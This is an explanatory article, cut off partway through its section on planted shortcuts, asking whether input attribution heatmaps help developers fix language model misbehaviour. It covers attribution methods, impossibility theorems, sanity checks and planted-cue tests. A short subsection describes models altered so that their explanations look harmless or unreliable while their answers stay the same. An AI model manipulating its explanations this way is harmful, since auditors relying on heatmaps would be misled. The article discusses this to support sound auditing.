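# Do input attribution scores help developers fix language model misbehaviour?

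## What attribution scores are and what counts as helping

Input attribution methods explain a model's output by giving each part of the input a numerical score. For a language model, the parts are the words or word fragments of the prompt, and each score estimates how much that part contributed to the output. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap, with darker colour behind higher-scoring words. Researchers also use the names saliency, salience and feature attribution. They developed these methods mainly for classifiers of images and short texts, and toolmakers have since adapted them for people who write prompts.

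Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, describe how a developer might use such a tool, which they built at Google. The developer is working on a feature that advises people on restaurant dishes. The prompt contains three worked examples and the details of a new diner, who likes cheese and cannot eat eggs. The model notes that quiche Lorraine contains eggs but still recommends trying it. The developer clicks on this recommendation, and a heatmap appears over the prompt. One of the darkest sentences is in the second worked example, where the analysis of an onion soup notes that the diner dislikes onions. The recommendation directly below it is "You have to try it", probably a copying mistake. The developer corrects the example and reruns the prompt.

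In this story the heatmap led the developer to the fault. But the developer may not have needed it, since the prompt held only three examples and anyone who read them would have come across the onion soup. To judge whether the scores helped, we need to know what they measure and what the developer would have done without them.

### The number under explanation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the tokens so far it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

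$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

where $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ therefore comes out of $T$ predictions, and its probability is their product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Attribution methods explain a single number, called the target. The developer chooses the target or, more often, leaves the tool's default in place. It can be the logit, probability or log-probability of one token. For a longer output, Captum, a software library from Meta, adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*). In contrastive attribution, the target is the logit of the token that the model wrote minus the logit of the token that it should have written. *Contrastive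 Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to benchmark failures, such as a comma in the answer to a prompt that forbade commas.

The choice of target can change the scores considerably. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, ran one attribution method on a small open model that answered 120 factual questions, and changed only the target. Scores for the logit and scores for the log-probability of the same token ranked the prompt tokens quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order. The difference comes from the softmax, which gives the same probabilities if every logit rises by the same amount. A prompt word that raises all the logits equally therefore scores highly when the target is a logit but zero when it is a log-probability.

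With a language model, unlike a classifier, developers must also choose whether to score the text the model has already generated. Those tokens become part of its input, so they can take a share of the total score. In Nguyen's experiment the model's own earlier output took 29% of the total, the question 25% and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) 10%. The remaining 36% went to the chat template's formatting tokens, which carry no content. If a summary contains an invented fact, and the scores are high for the half-finished summary but low for the source document, a developer might conclude that the source played no part. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy, because the scores show what made the next token predictable, not which passage of the source led the summary astray. To find that passage, the developer needs a tool that holds the generated text fixed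 and scores only the source. When Nguyen restricted the scores to the prompt in this way, about half of the five top-scoring prompt tokens changed. The choice also affects the repair, since the first set of scores points to the way the model generates text and the second to a passage in the document.

### How the methods compute a score

Write $f(x)$ for the target and $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$, the list of numbers that stands for that token inside the model. The cheapest methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the target changes when one nudges the embedding. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the gradient norm and gradient times input are

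$$A_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert_p \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

The gradient norm gives only the size of the sensitivity. Gradient times input also has a sign, so it can mark a token as lowering the output's score. Both need one forward and one backward pass through the model, whatever the length of the prompt, which is why Tenney and colleagues chose them for an interactive tool.

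A gradient describes the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ at $x = 2$. It rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ scores zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would wipe out the entire output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a neutral input $x'$, the baseline, to the real one:

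$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline, a property called completeness.

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Software approximates the integral by a sum, which takes between 20 and 300 evaluations. For text, the usual baseline replaces each embedding with a row of zeros. Most points on the line between zeros and a real embedding don't correspond to any word.

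Ablation avoids calculus. One removes a token, or puts something neutral in its place, and runs the model again:

$$A_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Ablation takes one extra run per token. Unlike gradient methods, it doesn't require access to the model's weights, so developers can use it on a commercial model over the internet if the service returns probabilities. However, a prompt with a token removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Miglani and colleagues use a prompt about a man who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. Removing "Palm" leaves a city that does not exist, and the model may react to that oddity. They recommend swapping in another real city and treating words that belong together as one unit. Ablation also misses redundancy. If a prompt states the same rule twice and either statement is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero.

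Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with redundancy by considering every combination. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty prompt one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the target rises as each one arrives. The Shapley value of a token is its average rise over all orders. With $N$ for the set of tokens and $f(S)$ for the target when only the tokens in $S$ are present, the formula is

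$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the full prompt and its output on the empty one. The number of subsets doubles with each additional token, so in practice software samples a few orders of adding the tokens and averages over those.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, also switches words on and off. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many variants $z$ of the input with some words missing, run the model on each, and fit a simple linear formula $g$ that predicts the results from the words present. They do so by minimising

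$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

with a cap on the number of words that $g$ may use. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for variants close to the original. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. They depend on the weights, which Ribeiro and colleagues set by a rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that one particular weighting turns the coefficients into Shapley values; their method SHAP builds on this result.

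Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the target and works backward through the network, dividing the number at each layer among the units that produced it. If unit $j$ has the value $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij}$ and the relevance $R_j$, the units below it receive

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A unit that supplied 30% of a sum gets roughly 30% of its relevance, and the total stays about the same from layer to layer. The formula covers sums, but a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, also multiplies. Its attention mechanism decides how much each token should draw on each of the others, and multiplies these attention weights by the content of the tokens. Earlier versions of LRP treat the attention weight as a constant and hand all the relevance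 to the content. No relevance then passes through the attention weights, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) points out, so the words that made the model look in a certain place get no credit for it. A newer variant, AttnLRP, gives half to each factor.

Which rule does better depends on the model. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested whether the subject of a sentence was among the two tokens that scored highest for the choice between a singular and a plural verb. On Llama-3.2-1B, it was among them in 88% of cases with AttnLRP and 69% with the older rule. On the small version of GPT-2, the older rule did slightly better, 74% to 71%, and they could not explain why.

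### One function, several answers

A toy function shows how far the methods can differ on a case without any mystery in it. Let

$$f(a,b) = 2a + b + 3ab$$

where $a$ and $b$ are 1 when a piece of text is in the prompt and 0 when it is missing. One might think of $a$ as the rule "respect dietary restrictions", $b$ as the fact "this diner cannot eat eggs", and $f$ as the logit for advising against the quiche. Each helps a little alone, and together they add another 3. With both present $f$ is 6, with only $a$ it is 2, with only $b$ it is 1, and with neither it is 0.

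Ablation scores $a$ at $6 - 1 = 5$ and $b$ at $6 - 2 = 4$. Gradient times input gives the same scores, because the slopes at this point are $2 + 3b = 5$ and $1 + 3a = 4$.

The Shapley value averages each variable's contribution over the two orders in which $a$ and $b$ can be added. $a$ contributes 2 if it is added first and 5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 3.5. $b$ contributes 1 or 4, so its value is 2.5. Integrated Gradients moves both variables from 0 to 1 together. When both equal $\alpha$, the slope for $a$ is $2 + 3\alpha$, which integrates to 3.5. The same calculation for $b$ gives 2.5.

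| Method | Score for *a* | Score for *b* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Gradient times input | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Shapley value | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| LRP, product split equally | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| LRP, *a* as a constant weight in the product | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The 5 and the 4 measure how far the target would fall if a developer removed one piece and left the other in place. Each figure includes the whole joint effect, so they add up to 9 even though there is only 6 to explain. The 3.5 and the 2.5 divide up the 6 by splitting the joint effect equally. They are fair shares, but no single edit produces them. Deleting $a$ from the full prompt lowers the target by 5, and adding $a$ to an empty prompt raises it by 2, so a developer who reads 3.5 as the effect of either edit will be wrong.

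In the last row, even the order changes, because LRP there treats $a$ as if it were an attention weight and assigns the whole joint effect to $b$. LIME can produce either of the main pairs of scores. Its coefficients are 3.5 and 2.5 if all four on-off combinations count equally, and 5 and 4 if the empty prompt has no weight.

The methods within each pair agree because the function is simple. Gradient times input matches ablation here because $f$ is linear in $a$ when $b$ is fixed, and linear in $b$ when $a$ is fixed. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give different scores on slightly more complicated functions. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 1$, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reports scores of 180 and 36 from Integrated Gradients and 170 and 46 from Shapley values. Both pairs add up to 216, and nothing in the function makes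 one division the correct one.

### From a score to a fix

After a developer has chosen a target and a method and produced a heatmap, several things must still go right before the model behaves better.

1. **The scores are faithful.** They reflect what the model relied on, as opposed to what looks plausible to a reader. There are disputes over what a score can show even in principle. In practice a developer can test individual scores. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of notes for a course on interpretability, uses the prompt "The capital of France is": if "France" scores highly, one changes it to "Italy" and checks that the answer changes to "Rome".

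2. **The reader interprets them correctly.** The toy function has already supplied one way to go wrong. The quiche supplies another. The dark sentence about the onion soup was perfectly accurate, and the mistake was in the line below it. A developer who took the colour to mean "this is the faulty text" would have rewritten the wrong sentence.

3. **They suggest a cause that was not already obvious.** If a model breaks a rule about eggs and the heatmap is dark over the word "eggs", the developer has learned very little. The onion soup was a better find, since it concerned another diner and another dish.

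4. **The resulting change removes the fault.** Tenney and colleagues include a case in which it did not. A model set up a school mathematics problem with the right numbers and then miscalculated. The heatmap was spread evenly over the earlier answers, and the developer guessed that some calculation notes in the prompt were distracting the model. With the notes gone, the heatmap concentrated on the relevant numbers, just as one would hope. The model still got the sum wrong.

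5. **The whole procedure beats working without scores.** The alternative is rarely idleness. A developer can read the prompt again, or make a counterfactual edit, which means changing something on purpose and rerunning the model. With three worked examples in the prompt, deleting each in turn takes three runs.

A weakness at any point limits the value of the rest. Most research on attribution methods studies whether the scores are faithful. Faithfulness is necessary for a reliable diagnosis, but it does not establish that anyone repairs a model faster. A successful fix also does not show that the scores were faithful, since a developer may fix a prompt after looking at a meaningless heatmap simply because it led them to reread the prompt.

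### Three tasks and a comparison

"Helping" can refer to at least three tasks, and evidence about one of them does not carry over to the others.

One is predicting what the model will do on an input the person has not seen it handle. Researchers call a model simulatable to the extent that people can do this. Prediction requires no knowledge of causes. Someone who has watched the restaurant model praise ten dishes in a row can predict its verdict on the eleventh without knowing why it praised the others.

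Another is finding a spurious cue, an input feature that the model relies on although it is irrelevant to the task. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This case is about as favourable to attribution as any could be, because the cue was a single word that anyone could see had nothing to do with religion, and the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

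Repairing the behaviour is a separate task from diagnosing it. Ribeiro and colleagues found that, without the headers, the classifier picked up the names of frequent posters, which would be no more useful on new messages. Acting on a correct diagnosis can therefore only partly fix the fault. A repair can also succeed without a diagnosis. In a continuation of the restaurant story, the developer adds two general principles at the top of the prompt, one of which asks for clear advice about dietary restrictions, and the model now writes that the quiche is not suitable. The developer uses the heatmap only afterwards, to check that the new principle had some influence.

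For all three tasks, the relevant quantity is uplift, the gain in success from having the tool:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{scores}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{no scores})$$

Measuring the second term requires a control group that gets no explanation. If 14 out of 20 developers repair a prompt with a heatmap, the heatmap could be very useful or the prompt could be easy to fix. If 14 out of 20 in the control group also repair it, the uplift is zero. The uplift can also be negative, when strong highlighting sends developers to the wrong paragraph. The restaurant story can't show whether the heatmap helped, because it follows a single developer who has the heatmap from the start.

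A study that compares two attribution methods has the same gap, because it can identify the better one even when both are worse than having no scores. The control group also needs the same time and freedom to edit and rerun the prompt, since working developers have both. Researchers can add a group that sees a heatmap with shuffled colours to test whether the content of the scores matters or only being encouraged to look again.

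## What theory and sanity checks say the scores can show

A developer who sees a high score on a sentence usually wants to know what would happen if the sentence changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that scores from two of the best-known methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can't show this alone, because models that respond in opposite ways can have the same score.

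### One score, opposite behaviours

A single input number $x$ is enough to show the problem. Suppose that the actual input is $x = 1$ and the baseline is 0, and compare three functions:

- $f(x) = x$
- $g(x) = 3x$ up to $x = \tfrac12$, and $2 - x$ from there on
- $h(x) = 1 - x$ up to $x = \tfrac12$, and $x$ from there on

| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Score of *x* | Effect of raising *x* a little above 1 |
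|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| *g* | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |
| *h* | 1 | 1 | 0 | output rises |

Integrated Gradients gives $x$ a score equal to the function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline. The functions $f$ and $g$ therefore get the same positive score, although increasing $x$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$. The score for $h$ is zero, although $h$ is identical to $f$ above one half. So a positive score doesn't show that increasing $x$ would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't show that $x$ makes no difference.

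With only one input, completeness forces these numbers on any method that has the property. For models with many inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues add a second property, linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature must get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. For such a model the two properties fix every score:

$$\Phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\,[f_j(X_j)]$$

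Here $X_j$ comes from the baseline, which is one neutral input for Integrated Gradients and a sample of training data for SHAP. The formula contains the function's value at the input and its average value at the baseline, but no term for its slope.

The theorem treats the reader of the scores as someone testing a hypothesis. The reader picks a feature and an interval around its current value, and has two ideas about what the model does inside that interval, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. After looking at the scores, the reader decides whether to reject the first idea. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first idea when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the least favourable model that fits the idea in question. For every complete and linear method, and every rule for reading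 its scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gets 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering "it falls" gets 0 and 1. No rule for reading the scores does better than these.

The result rests on two assumptions. The first is that the baseline reaches outside the interval, as a row of zeros or a set of training examples normally does. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with functions made of straight segments outside it. Large enough networks of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, meet this condition. As in the example of $g$ and $h$ above, the proof keeps the function's behaviour near the input and changes it elsewhere to produce any desired score. The scores therefore fail to describe the model's behaviour near the input, which is what the reader wants to know about, because they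 also depend on what the model does at a distant baseline.

The theorem describes the worst case over all models in the class, which training may never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the simple functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score disagreed with the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained ten small networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image collections, then used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tables but no better than chance on images. The image tests were demanding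 because they used individual pixels as features, and none of the experiments used text. For a language model, the theorem therefore removes a guarantee but doesn't give an error rate.

### What escapes the theorem

Linear models are an exception because their slope is the same everywhere, and nearly linear models come close. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) showed in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that if a complete and linear method also gives zero to any feature the model does not use, its scores equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder whose bound shrinks as the model's curvature decreases.

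The plain gradient also escapes if the change is small enough, because it is the local slope and involves no baseline. How small the change must be depends on the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows the functions the model could be to a less complex set. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random noise. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model may be any differentiable function, since the function can curve away from that slope right next to the input. The gradient becomes informative if we know limits on the function's slopes and curvature. Their analysis is about tabular data, but developers of language models rarely know such limits either.

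The most practical escape is to run the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that varies a feature at random $n$ times and reports a dependence if the output moves. It never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the output change one wants to detect, $\delta$ the range over which the feature varies and $L$ the steepest slope the model can have. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. For ten features varied together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the cost at roughly 20,000 runs, because the space to search grows exponentially. Someone repairing a prompt has an easier task. They usually care about one particular edit, and running the edited prompt answers the question directly, or after a few repeats if the model picks its words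 at random.

The theorem also does not strictly cover a method that fails to be complete in practice, meaning that its scores do not add up to the total they should. Nguyen found this with Integrated Gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. As the calculation moves from the baseline to the real input, the choice of sub-networks jumps, and gradients do not capture these jumps. With 200 steps, the scores missed the total by a median of 47%. When Nguyen held the choice of sub-networks fixed, the gap fell to 17%. The rankings still carried some information. For 91% of the tokens being explained, perturbing tokens in order of score affected the target more than perturbing them in random order, and restoring them in order of score beat random order for 78%. Beating random order is a weak test, but guessing would not have passed it so often.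 How far the scores were from completeness was also a poor guide to how well they ranked the tokens.

The theorem needs one more adjustment before it fits prompts. Its proof lets a feature take any value in an interval, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few discrete values. But a sentence in a prompt is either present or absent. If only one sentence could change, a complete score would equal the effect of deleting it, which is what a developer wants to know. If two or more can change, the score may not equal that effect.

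### Two causes where one would do

Imagine a customer-service prompt that gives an outdated rule, "refunds take 30 days", in two places. Either line is enough to make the model repeat it. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when the respective line is in the prompt and 0 when it is missing, and let $f$ be 1 when the model gives the outdated answer. Then

$$f(a,b) = \max(a,b)$$

and with both lines present, $f(1,1) = 1$.

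Ablation misses this kind of redundancy because each line scores $1 - 1 = 0$. An irrelevant line about shipping costs would also score 0, so the scores give the developer no reason to look at the two lines that matter.

For the Shapley value, we need to decide what a missing line means. Setting it to a fixed value, here 0, is what Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call a single-reference value function. The formula from the previous section then becomes

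$$\phi_a = \tfrac12\,[f(1,0) - f(0,0)] + \tfrac12\,[f(1,1) - f(0,1)] = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 0.5$$

By symmetry, $\phi_b$ is also 0.5. (Integrated Gradients integrates along the line $a = b$, where the maximum has a corner and no gradient, so the split depends on a software convention.) These scores identify the two lines responsible for the outdated answer. But a developer who takes 0.5 to mean that deleting one line removes half the problem will still get the outdated answer after deleting it.

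In a second version of the example, the fault needs both lines. One might contain the old rule and the other might tell the model to quote rules word for word, and removing either line would make the model give the right answer. The function is then $\min(a,b)$, and the Shapley values are the same as before.

| | Ablation scores | Shapley values | After deleting one line | After deleting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
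| Either line is enough, max(*a*,*b*) | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | still wrong | fixed |
| Both lines are needed, min(*a*,*b*) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | fixed | fixed |

This is a small example of the impossibility result, since two models with identical scores need different repairs. Ablation tells these two models apart, but it cannot distinguish a redundant line from an irrelevant one. Testing all four combinations of keeping or deleting two lines would distinguish these cases, but a prompt with 40 sentences has 780 pairs, and larger groups can be redundant too. Shapley values could help by producing a shortlist of lines to delete together.

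Redundancy also makes scores unstable when someone retrains the model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied features that carry nearly the same information, such as income and debt ratio in a lending model. Equally good models can rely on one or the other. Caraker and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking can then reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of features in order. For two interchangeable features, the order can flip in up to half of all retraining runs, and 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed showed some instability of this kind. Averaging the scores of 25 or more models removes the instability but leaves some features tied. Training that many is practical for a small lending model but hardly for a language model. Developers who only edit prompts can ignore this instability because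 their model stays fixed, but those who fine-tune between tests should not read much into two similar cues swapping ranks.

### Stating the question first

"Why did the model write this?" can mean several things, so Nguyen proposes that anyone who publishes or uses attribution scores should first write down which question they mean, in what he calls an Attribution Contract. The contract has five elements, abbreviated as SCOPE: the score to explain, the conditioning (what stays fixed), the output of interest, the process by which the model generates text, and the features eligible to receive a share.

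Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". If all earlier tokens are scored for their influence on *noir*, most of the total goes to *Le chien est*, because those words make an adjective likely. If the French words are held fixed and only the prompt tokens are scored, "black" scores highest. Both heatmaps are correct, but reading the first as if it were about the prompt would be the self-attribution fallacy from the previous section.

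The contract matters most when somebody acts on the scores. Suppose a model summarises a company's annual report and gives a profit figure that is wrong. A developer could choose either of these contracts:

| Element | All tokens eligible | Only the report eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Score | log-probability of the wrong figure | the same |
| Conditioning | nothing fixed | the summary so far stays fixed |
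| Output | the wrong figure | the same |
| Process | one token after another | the same |
| Eligible features | the report and the summary so far | the report |

A developer might try different fixes for the same model depending on which tokens are scored. If all tokens are scored, the highest scores might fall on "profits rose to", which the model had just written. That would suggest a fault in how the model continues its own text, and the developer might have it copy out the relevant figures before it writes any prose. If only the report's tokens are scored, the highest score might fall on a table row with last year's numbers, and the obvious fix would be to label the row more clearly.

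Scores under the restricted contract can also mislead. They add up to what the report contributed *given* the summary so far, which may be little. A heatmap normally scales its colours to the range of the scores, so some passage of the report will look dark even if the report hardly mattered. Users could notice this only if the tool also showed the total.

Nguyen also says to check attribution scores by perturbing only the eligible features and measuring the change in the score specified in the contract. If the target is a whole passage, this means computing the probability of the original passage after the edit, without generating a new one. A developer who reruns an edited prompt instead gets newly generated text. An edit can therefore make the original wrong sentence far less probable, so that the scores pass the check, while the model still makes the same mistake in other words.

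### Do the scores depend on the model at all?

A score can help with debugging only if it changes when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output layer and working down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

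Plain gradients changed when layers of the network were randomised, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap however much of the network was random. For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the heatmaps were compared. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute score remained similar. With signs kept, however, the correlation with the original scores fell to about zero almost as soon as randomisation began. They also showed that an edge detector, which involves no trained model, produces images much like some of these heatmaps.

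A method fails the test if its heatmap is the same for a trained network and a random one. Such a heatmap cannot show what the network learned in training, and a developer should not expect it to differ between a faulty model and a repaired one. Passing the test shows only that the scores depend on the weights in some way, which may still be the wrong way.

Later papers dispute how often a failed sanity check shows a flaw in the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some failures may come from the choice of task. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained and an untrained network might both highlight it, and both heatmaps would be reasonable. They designed tasks where the correct heatmap has to differ between the two networks. In one, the network saw an object from each of two groups and had to name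 the object from the first group, ignoring the other. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different heatmaps for trained and untrained networks. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful method must depend on the model, but they think the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to both the measurement and the randomising. The usual measure of similarity between two heatmaps gives the best result to pure noise, because two noisy pictures never look alike, so a method can do well by being noisy. Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no layer above can respond to it, and a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank before and after randomising. Some networks also have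 skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. In one such network, the outputs before and after randomising a layer remained clearly correlated. Transformers have skip connections too, so this objection carries over to language models.

Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which did poorly on the randomisation test, clearly beat gradient methods on a test that covers parts of the image and tracks the prediction. Neither test is neutral, since one uses a broken model and the other uses damaged images. The replies don't overturn the basic requirement, but they undermine the use of the randomisation test to rank methods. Researchers still run that test. For example, *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it to image models with other similarity measures and omits the disputed one, citing Binder and colleagues.

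Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the one direct repeat of the randomisation test on text, in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. They fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether film reviews were positive, and then randomised it layer by layer. The median similarity between the new Integrated Gradients scores and the originals soon fell close to zero. On images, the same method had kept the outline of the object. They explain the difference by the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in the formula. For an image with a black baseline, this factor is the image itself, so the image stays visible in the scores whatever the gradients are. For text, the software adds up the scores across all the numbers in a word's embedding, and positive and negative values largely cancel.

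The best-known failures on images are therefore not evidence against the same methods on text. But the text model tested was BERT with a classifier on top, which makes a single decision about a short review. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on a current generative model, so even this modest requirement remains unchecked for the heatmaps that developers look at today.

### When methods disagree

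*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) compared three gradient methods on models that predict the next word. After "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", one model predicted "are", and each method scored the words differently. Ding and Koehn used grammar to judge which method to believe. If a model correctly predicts a plural verb, a plural noun should score higher than every singular noun in the sentence. They replaced the model's output layer with one that predicts only singular or plural, so that other reasons for choosing the verb would not interfere.

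On newspaper sentences where a transformer got the verb's number right, SmoothGrad passed in 85% of cases and Integrated Gradients in 74%. The plain gradient, multiplied by the input, passed in 55%, the same as random scores. With an LSTM, an older type of network, Integrated Gradients did best at 86%, and the plain gradient fell to 48%, below random. The best method therefore differed between the two models. Both were small by today's standards, and the test assumes that models use grammar as people do. If a model picked the right verb because of some other word, a faithful method would fail the test. Researchers can rule this out only if they know the true cause, for instance because they planted it in the training data.

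Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Often no method is wrong and they measure different things, as ablation and Shapley values did for the toy function in the previous section. Two heatmaps contradict each other only if they share a target, a baseline and a set of eligible tokens but imply different results for the same edit. The developer can then test them by making the edit and checking the result.

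Agreement between attribution methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that methods that share a few common properties all reduce to something close to gradient times input when the model is nearly linear, so three such methods that agree may provide no more evidence than one.

### Models altered to mislead

People can also deliberately make scores wrong. Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite attacks that alter a heatmap through nearly invisible changes to the image. Other attacks alter the model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau mention researchers who fine-tuned a network to make its heatmaps unreliable, and Günther and colleagues mention work on developing models whose explanations always look harmless.

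The impossibility theorem shows why this is possible. Integrated Gradients on text normally compares the prompt with a row of zeros, an input that no user ever types. A model's owner could in principle change the scores by changing what the model computes there, without altering any answer that users see. Similarly, the function $h$ matched $f$ everywhere near the input but lowered the score from 1 to 0.

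Developers fixing their own prompts have little reason to fear that someone has altered the model to produce misleading scores. The risk is real for someone who downloads a model from a stranger, or for an auditor who accepts a heatmap as proof that a lending model ignores an applicant's sex. The auditor would do better to change the sex on the application and run the model again, because altering a model to hide its use of sex from the heatmap does not by itself change its answer to the edited application.

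## Tests with planted cues and planted bugs

A developer may want to know whether the name "eastwood" in a film review influenced a classifier's prediction. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran four attribution methods on such a case in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. The gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score of all the words, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gave it a middling one. The developer can't tell from the heatmaps alone which method is right, because nobody knows what the classifier relied on.

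Researchers get around this by planting the cause themselves. They add a spurious cue to the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and count how often an attribution method ranks the cue at the top.

### Planting a shortcut in a text classifier

The protocol of Bastings and colleagues begins with the type of shortcut that a developer would like to find. They chose three types and built them from artificial tokens that did not occur in the original data:

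- **Single token.** The token "#0" anywhere in the text means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context.** "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if another special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are in the text, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The two-token types imitate a real fault. Earlier researchers had found that BERT classifiers largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A "3" alone doesn't show whether the reviewer liked the film, so the model must have learned a combination of words in a certain order.

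To create the mixed training data, Bastings and colleagues copied texts from a real dataset, inserted the special tokens at random positions and set the labels by the rule. Adding these copies made the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single special tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone didn't predict the label.

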